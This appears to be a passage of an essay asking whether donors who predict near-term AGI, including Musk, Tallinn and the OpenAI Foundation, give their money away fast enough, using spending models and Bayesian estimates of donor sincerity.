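Musk has said that it is "very difficult to give money away for the reality of goodness" (Fortune, 2025). According to The Economist, he regards his businesses as his great contribution to humanity, with Tesla making electric cars, SpaceX exploring space and the social network X hosting political debate.

Good arguments support this view. A charity that developed reusable rockets would need new donations every year, while a profitable company can pay for its own growth and attract outside investment. Tesla did much to make electric cars a mass-market product, and it is hard to think of a grant that could have done the same. Musk also holds more than 80% of SpaceX's votes, and he told The Economist that he wants this control so that the company keeps working towards a colony on Mars even when that reduces its short-term profits. If the companies do more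 good per dollar than charities, selling shares to fund charities would be a mistake.

But this is mainly an argument for building the companies, which would keep their engineers and equipment if Musk gave away much of his stake. He might lose some votes, though Anthropic's founders have found a way to keep voting control while giving away most of their shares. Selling a very large stake quickly could also depress the share price and make it harder for the company to raise money. That is a reason to spread the giving over several years, but it hardly explains a rate of 0.05%.

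The argument also fits poorly with Musk's forecasts. If AI surpasses all of humanity by 2031, his AI business will probably matter far more than his cars or rockets. Whether that business counts as philanthropy depends on whether its existence makes AGI safer. Musk could say that the world needs a developer who takes the danger seriously. Tallinn had a similar hope for Anthropic, but he also worried about adding another competitor to the race, and that worry applies to Musk's company too. In July 2026 Musk proposed that leading AI companies spend a week or two inspecting one another's models before release. This might reduce the risk, but it would cost so little that it doesn't affect how fast he should give.

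Musk also promised to give his money away when he signed the Giving Pledge in 2012, which suggests he did not see running companies as a substitute for giving. Tronco cites a Forbes estimate that his fortune was $812 billion in November 2026, so the pledge now covers more than $400 billion.

In July 2026 the economist Daron Acemoglu challenged Musk to pledge his entire fortune to charity by 2036, since by Musk's own account he would have no use for money after that. Musk replied, "I am actually going to do something along these lines!" but did not elaborate (Lake, 2026, *A Nobel economist challenged Elon Musk to donate his entire $1T fortune*).

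Acemoglu's proposal is a clever test of belief, because someone who is certain that money will soon be worthless loses nothing by promising to give it up. It is less useful as a plan for giving, because if Musk is right and waits until 2036 to keep the promise, charities will receive worthless money. To give away $812 billion evenly over ten years, he would need to donate about $81 billion a year, roughly 200 times what his foundation gave in 2025.

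Musk fails LEVEL more clearly than any other donor discussed so far. At the 2025 rate of giving, the foundation's assets would last forty years with no investment return, and his whole fortune would last about two thousand years. The Economist wrote that he "continues to act as if" his beliefs about AI and money "were not true". He may instead believe the forecasts but not think donations do much good, in which case even a very short timeline would give him little reason to donate.

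The Musk Foundation's giving fell by about 16% in 2025 while its assets rose. No filing yet covers the months since Musk moved up his forecast for the end of money. He has never publicly given AGI as a reason for the foundation's pace of giving, and his reply to Acemoglu is too vague to count as a pledge.

| | Bankman-Fried | Buterin | Musk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timeline | None of his own; his fund's head put AGI at 20% by 2043 and 60% by 2100 | Longer than "AI 2027"; no median | AI may surpass all humans combined by about 2031; money meaningless by 2036 |
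| Stated giving horizon | Nearly all his wealth, no date | None known | Most of his wealth, in his lifetime or will |
| Main vehicle | FTX Future Fund | Direct gifts of cryptocurrency | Musk Foundation |
| Amounts | About $160 million committed by September 2022 | About $665 million to one AI safety group in 2021; much smaller gifts since | $160 million in 2022, $237 million in 2023, $474 million in 2024, nearly $400 million in 2025 |
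| LEVEL | Passes only with no investment return, and the fortune proved illusory | Cannot be judged | Fails |
| CHANGE | Too short a record | No sign of speeding up | No sign beyond catching up with the legal minimum |
| REASONS | Partly passes: forecast affected what the fund supported | Fails: no link to timelines known | Fails: no link to timelines stated |

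## What a donor's pace shows about the donor's beliefs

The Economist's complaint that Musk acts as if his own forecasts were false is one version of an argument that critics make about many donors who talk about AGI:

1. A person who expects AGI within a few years would spend their charitable money now.
2. This donor is not spending it now.
3. So this donor doesn't really expect AGI within a few years, or says so only for effect.

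The conclusion follows if both premises are true. Outsiders seldom know enough about a donor's assets to be certain how fast the donor is giving, but Musk's rate of about 0.05% a year leaves little doubt. The claim that any believer would spend now is much easier to dispute, because one sincere believer with a good reason to wait would disprove it.

A user of an effective altruism forum drew the same kind of conclusion from bets. The user offered to bet against short AI timelines, but few people accepted, and the user thought the more likely explanation was that people did not actually believe in short timelines. Another user answered that even someone who wanted to advertise their beliefs would look for a more prominent opponent.

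### The call for the OpenAI Foundation to spend sooner

The OpenAI Foundation is the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), which quotes the New York Times, puts its assets at the end of 2025 at about $140.2 billion of equity in the company and rights to another $26.8 billion of shares. It gave away about $41 million that year. This was 0.025% of its year-end assets, but that percentage is an unfair measure of its pace because it began the year with only about $14 million and OpenAI did not finish the restructuring until October.

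Beaty (2026), in *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1 billion to mitigate some of the jobs*, reported in March that the Foundation had promised $1 billion of grants, or about 0.6% of those assets. Davidmanheim (2026), in *$1 billion is not enough*, called this far too little and argued for faster spending in each of three possible futures:

- OpenAI's value keeps growing quickly through ordinary progress in AI. The Foundation should then spend much of the gain, which would mean tens of billions of dollars a year.
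- OpenAI builds AI powerful enough to transform the world. Everyone becomes so much richer that the Foundation's grants hardly matter. OpenAI has said it expects AGI within five years, so the Foundation should provisionally plan to spend everything within a decade.
- The AI boom ends in a crash. The Foundation should sell shares now, while the price is high.

To spend $167 billion in ten years, the Foundation would have to give about $17 billion a year if its investments earned nothing, or $23 billion a year if they earned 7%.

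Only the case for spending before transformative AI depends on a forecast of AGI. The risk of a crash is a reason to sell shares, but the Foundation could put the proceeds into other investments and still give slowly. If OpenAI's value keeps multiplying, waiting looks attractive. Michael Townsend suggested in the comments that many charities would rather have $10,000 in six years than $100 today. Davidmanheim replied that with growth that fast, the Foundation could give away $20 billion a year and lose only about 13% of its eventual wealth. This shows that the Foundation could afford to give early, but not that $100 given early would do more good than the $10,000 it might have become, though Davidmanheim also thought it would be far harder to spend a large share of $15 trillion than of $150 billion.

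Another commenter, Tobias Häberli, thought $1 billion was not slow for a new foundation, since Coefficient Giving took more than a decade to reach that level. He suggested a public target, perhaps 5% of assets a year by 2028, or about $8.4 billion at the 2025 valuation. Davidmanheim called this "insanely conservative" for people with such short timelines, and said the Foundation could give through GiveWell or Coefficient Giving while it hired its own staff. Since then it has roughly kept its promise. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), the Foundation approved $1 billion of grants in the eight months to early December and has paid out several hundred million.

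Häberli also asked whose forecast the critics meant. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, expects AGI soon, but he was one of eight directors, and outsiders know little about the others' views. The OpenAI Foundation announced in September that Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, had joined the board, so the mix of views may have changed. Davidmanheim accepted Häberli's point but replied that directors who expect AGI later should be stopping Altman from making ever larger bets on AI.

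Davidmanheim's post compares OpenAI's professed views with the Foundation's budget and finds that they don't match. That complaint would be fair whatever the directors privately believe, so the post didn't have to show that anyone was insincere. Critics need much less evidence to allege inconsistency than to allege bad faith. But the complaint still relies on the claim that short timelines call for fast spending.

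### Uncertainty about the date

Suppose a donor thinks AGI is equally likely to arrive in 3 years or in 20, and that money will be useless afterwards. Under Dickens's method, the donor plans to give away half the fortune evenly over three years and the other half evenly over twenty. The donor therefore gives 19.2% of starting wealth a year for three years and, if AGI hasn't arrived, 2.5% a year for the next seventeen. The table compares this with other plans, ignoring investment returns. The last row shows Tallinn's 2024 pace, assuming he had $3 billion.

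| Plan | Share spent if AGI comes in 3 years | Share spent if AGI comes in 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 33.3% a year for 3 years | 100% | 100%, with nothing left for the last 17 years |
| 5% a year for 20 years | 15% | 100% |
| 19.2% a year, then 2.5% | 57.5% | 100% |
| 1.7% a year | 5% | 34% |

A donor who spends everything early has nothing to give in the seventeen years before a late AGI, while one who gives 5% a year wastes 85% of the money if AGI comes early. The split avoids both extremes. So uncertainty is a good reason not to spend everything at once, but it supports a moderate pace rather than a very slow one. Under Dickens's method, the donor gives at least 5% a year for the first three years, whatever odds they put on these two dates. A donor who was sure of the date would start at 1.7% only if AGI were about 59 years away.

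Other models make slow giving easier to justify. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Giving Now vs. Later?* finds that even a one-decade timeline justifies spending only 5% a year for that decade, and 1–2% a year afterwards if AGI still hasn't appeared. The post calls its model a toy with many unrealistic simplifications. Cook and Corlouer recommend anything from 5% to 35%, but in most of their cases the best schedule is only 5–15% better than spending just the interest. Given that small difference, a sincere donor could decide that speed isn't the main thing to get right.

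In 2025, Tallinn's first reason for having no end plan was uncertainty. That is a weak reason, because the split in the table is a plan for someone who doesn't know when AGI will come. Dickens also advises redoing the calculation before every donation, since each year without AGI is new information. Tallinn could fairly say that a schedule he would rewrite every spring isn't worth publishing, but he would still have to decide how much to give each spring, and taking his uncertainty into account would help him do that.

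A donor might instead keep the money and wait for a warning. *Neartermists should consider AGI timelines in their spending decisions* suggests that funders who focus on people alive today could prepare to spend everything quickly when they get a "heads-up" that AGI is coming. But the warning may come too late. The AI Futures Project moved its forecasts sharply in a single update in November 2026, and a round of the Survival and Flourishing Fund takes at least six months.

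### Nothing good to spend it on

Tallinn's other reason was that even if he knew money would stop mattering in two years, it would not be obvious what to spend it on. A donor could say this and still sincerely believe that AGI is near. AI safety has a limited number of competent organisations, and Tallinn thinks many projects that look helpful may do harm.

But the answer is hard to defend if taken literally. If money is about to become worthless, a donor should prefer any use that does some good to keeping it. Davidmanheim says GiveDirectly, which gives cash to poor people, could use billions more, and it's hard to see how that would speed up the race to AGI. In the comments on *Do short AI timelines demand short giving timelines*, the original poster quoted Jackson Wagner's earlier remark that a funder who responds to imminent AGI by rushing money into quick welfare gains "almost seems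 like parody". Wagner thought such a funder should try to influence the coming changes. That is a reason to look for good AI projects first, but it doesn't justify keeping money that none of them can use.

Tallinn was answering a stranger's question in a comment thread, so he may have meant only that he saw no obvious way to reduce AI risk with that much money. That would be a much better reason, but it has little to do with timelines, since he could give the same answer if he expected AGI in 2060.

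### Waiting until money can do more

Some donors may expect a dollar to do more good just before AGI, or during the intelligence explosion, than it does today. In the July 2026 podcast, Forethought's researchers discussed a period of "crazy philanthropic bargains", in which AI makes intellectual work very cheap and donors who adapt faster than large institutions can buy a lot of it. A donor who waits also learns which projects are worth funding. One forum commenter illustrated this with made-up numbers. They valued giving $1 to their favourite project now as much as giving it $1.70 in a year, but only as much as having $1.40 to spend on any project in a year, because they might have found a better one by then. They would therefore wait only if they expected to earn more than 40% on the money over that year.

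Several people have objected that money can't buy everything at the last minute. MacAskill himself worried that large-scale philanthropy may depend on learning from real projects one step at a time, which no amount of AI labour could speed up. A commenter on Manifund's reply to MacAskill said that growing plants in simulated nuclear winter conditions and building pilot factories take a long time and might be needed before AGI raises the risk of war. Mowshowitz, quoted in the same thread, objected that by the time of the explosion we may be dead or have already lost, and that if we are winning, other people will provide plenty of money.

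Carol N, who wrote Manifund's reply, thought the two men also differed about values. MacAskill believes that some futures in which humanity survives are far better than others, and that steering towards the best ones therefore matters more than preventing extinction. It may be easier to see how to do that once the explosion has begun. Someone who cares mainly about preventing extinction has more reason to spend beforehand. Two sincere donors with the same AGI forecast could therefore give at very different rates.

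Forethought's researchers thought the argument for waiting was much weaker for small donors. If AGI is decades away, a donor who waited may have plenty of money but few good ways to use it, because the field may be more crowded by then or the most important work may have moved to China. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* mentions both possibilities in a scenario where AI research is not fully automated until 2045.

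### If money still matters after AGI

A donor who expects money to keep its value after AGI has no deadline for giving it away. In the discussion of short giving timelines, Caleb Maresca suggested that wealth could matter more after AGI and pointed out that billions of people might be out of work and need help. AGI could also go well for humans but badly for animals, so there might be a lot left to fund.

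Tristan Cook, who co-wrote the 2022 spending model, replied that the most likely outcome was human disempowerment or extinction, and that even the good outcomes might be too strange for anyone to predict what would happen to private wealth. Wagner agreed that money would probably stop being useful eventually, and objected to betting everything on one future in which the rich still rule. But Wagner expected a period in which human-level AI was changing the economy and ordinary people could still affect the result. Donors would have more money then and a clearer idea of what to fund, but so would everyone else.

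I don't think outsiders can settle this question, and a sincere donor could take either side. But a donor who has publicly taken a side should act on it. Musk says money will mean nothing by 2036, so he can't explain his slow giving by saying he will need the money after that.

### Assets the donor can't sell, and advisers who decide

Some donors cannot spend quickly. Anthropic's founders are under a lock-up, and Tallinn says illiquidity has limited his grants. This fully explains a few years of slow payments, but not a lack of commitments. A donor with locked-up shares can still promise a charity $10 million on a fixed date after the lock-up ends, and the charity can start planning for it.

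The OpenAI Foundation could sell some of its shares without losing control of the company. According to Davidmanheim, it keeps sole authority to appoint the company's directors as long as it holds a special class of shares. Davidmanheim also argued that if the sales made the share price collapse, this would only prove that the shares were overvalued. That doesn't seem to follow, since selling a very large block of shares quickly can push down the share price of a sound company too.

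When advisers choose the grants, the pace may reflect their caution rather than the donor's beliefs. Coefficient Giving's July 2026 announcement implies that its staff had been holding back Good Ventures' giving. Advisers' caution is a good excuse for a slow pace over a year or two, but a weaker one over a decade, because the donor chose the advisers and could have replaced them or told them to lower their standards for grants.

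### Fast givers who have no view on AGI

Neither slow nor fast giving proves what a donor believes about when AGI will arrive. A 70-year-old who wants to give everything away by 85 must give about 6.7% of their starting wealth a year. Dickens's method recommends the same pace to someone who is sure AGI is fifteen years away, so an outsider who saw only the grants couldn't tell the two donors apart.

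A donor can also give quickly without expecting AGI soon, or without thinking about AGI at all. Some people enjoy seeing the results, dislike being so rich, or are funding work on a problem that is urgent for reasons other than AGI. When Tuna talked about spending down faster, her example was lead poisoning. Buterin had to move fast in 2021 because his tokens might have crashed. The FTX Future Fund gave quickly under a director who thought AGI was probably more than fifty years away. Manifund's example of a donor who went quickly from small gifts to huge ones is MacKenzie Scott, whose fortune came from Amazon.

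### How far slow giving should move an outsider

Call a donor sincere if they really hold the forecast they state. Suppose an outsider is 80% confident that a donor is sincere, and thinks a sincere donor would give slowly with probability 0.6 and an insincere one with probability 0.8. The donor then gives slowly. By Bayes' rule, the outsider's new confidence should be

0.8 × 0.6 / (0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.8) = 0.48 / 0.64 = 75%.

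So the critics' main evidence changes the outsider's estimate by five percentage points. The table shows how the answer changes if we vary only the chance that a sincere donor gives slowly.

| Chance that a sincere donor gives slowly | Confidence after slow giving | Confidence after fast giving |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 33% | 95% |
| 0.3 | 60% | 93% |
| 0.6 | 75% | 89% |
| 0.8 | 80% | 80% |

Critics who treat slow giving as nearly decisive evidence of insincerity are in effect using the top row, which gives a sincere donor only a 0.1 chance of giving slowly. I think the chance is well above 0.1, because MacAskill takes near-term AGI very seriously and still argues for waiting, and some donors have assets they can't sell. The chance that an insincere donor gives slowly is probably above the 0.8 used in the table, since Reich put the usual giving rate for the newly rich at 1–1.5% a year. But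 raising it to 0.95 only lowers the chance that a slow donor is sincere from 75% to 72%.

Several slow years are stronger evidence than one, but they overlap as evidence, because whatever kept the donor from giving in one year, such as a lock-up or a cautious adviser, is likely to be there in the next. If the years were independent, five slow ones would lower the outsider's confidence from 80% to about 49%. The actual drop should be smaller.

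The outsider's starting point matters more than any of this. People who sell shares in AI companies can profit when investors believe that AGI is close, so it is reasonable to start with less trust in their forecasts. An outsider who starts at 30% ends at 24% after a year of slow giving, so most of the doubt comes from the donor's motives and very little from the pace of giving.

### Evidence that would tell us more

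A written spending plan with dates would be much better evidence than a yearly total. Suppose 30% of sincere donors would publish a plan to spend most of their money before their forecast date for AGI, and only 3% of insincere ones would. Seeing such a plan would raise the outsider's confidence in a donor's sincerity from 80% to 98%. Not seeing one would lower it only to 74%, because most sincere donors wouldn't publish a plan either. Häberli's target of 5% by 2028 would be a plan of this kind for the OpenAI Foundation. The Foundation has committed to giving $25 billion in all but has set no date, and Davidmanheim was willing to concede if it gave that much within two years.

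The length of a grant can also be evidence of a donor's AGI timeline, but only when it is unusual. Coefficient Giving's two-year grant to Redwood and three-year grant to Epoch fit a short timeline, but many funders who never think about AGI also make grants of two or three years. An endowment or a ten-year research programme would be stronger evidence, because a donor confident that AGI was two years away would have little reason to fund either.

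Even a sincere donor should plan to spend some money after the forecast date. In the example with AGI in 3 or 20 years, the donor sets aside 42.5% of the fortune for the years after the earlier date. Outsiders therefore need to compare the share of committed money scheduled for after a given date with the probability the donor puts on AGI by then. A donor who gives an 80% chance of AGI by 2029 but schedules 70% of their payments for the 2030s would need to explain the mismatch.

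The best evidence that a donor's forecast affects its pace would be the donor announcing a new forecast and a new budget together. Coefficient Giving came close in September 2026, when it named shorter timelines as its first reason for giving more to AI safety, but it was also expecting a wave of new donors. A donor slowing down after its timelines lengthened would be even more convincing, because many things make a growing foundation spend more, but few would make it cut its budget just after its forecast moved from 2028 to 2035.

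Donors who want to wait could make themselves believable too. They could write down in advance what they would treat as a warning that AGI was close, and how much they would spend in the year after that warning. Or they could give up control of the money. Forethought's researchers discussed handing it irrevocably to an independent foundation whose constitution binds it to the donor's original aims. A donor who did this would still count as a slow giver by every measure used so far, but could no longer decide to keep the money.
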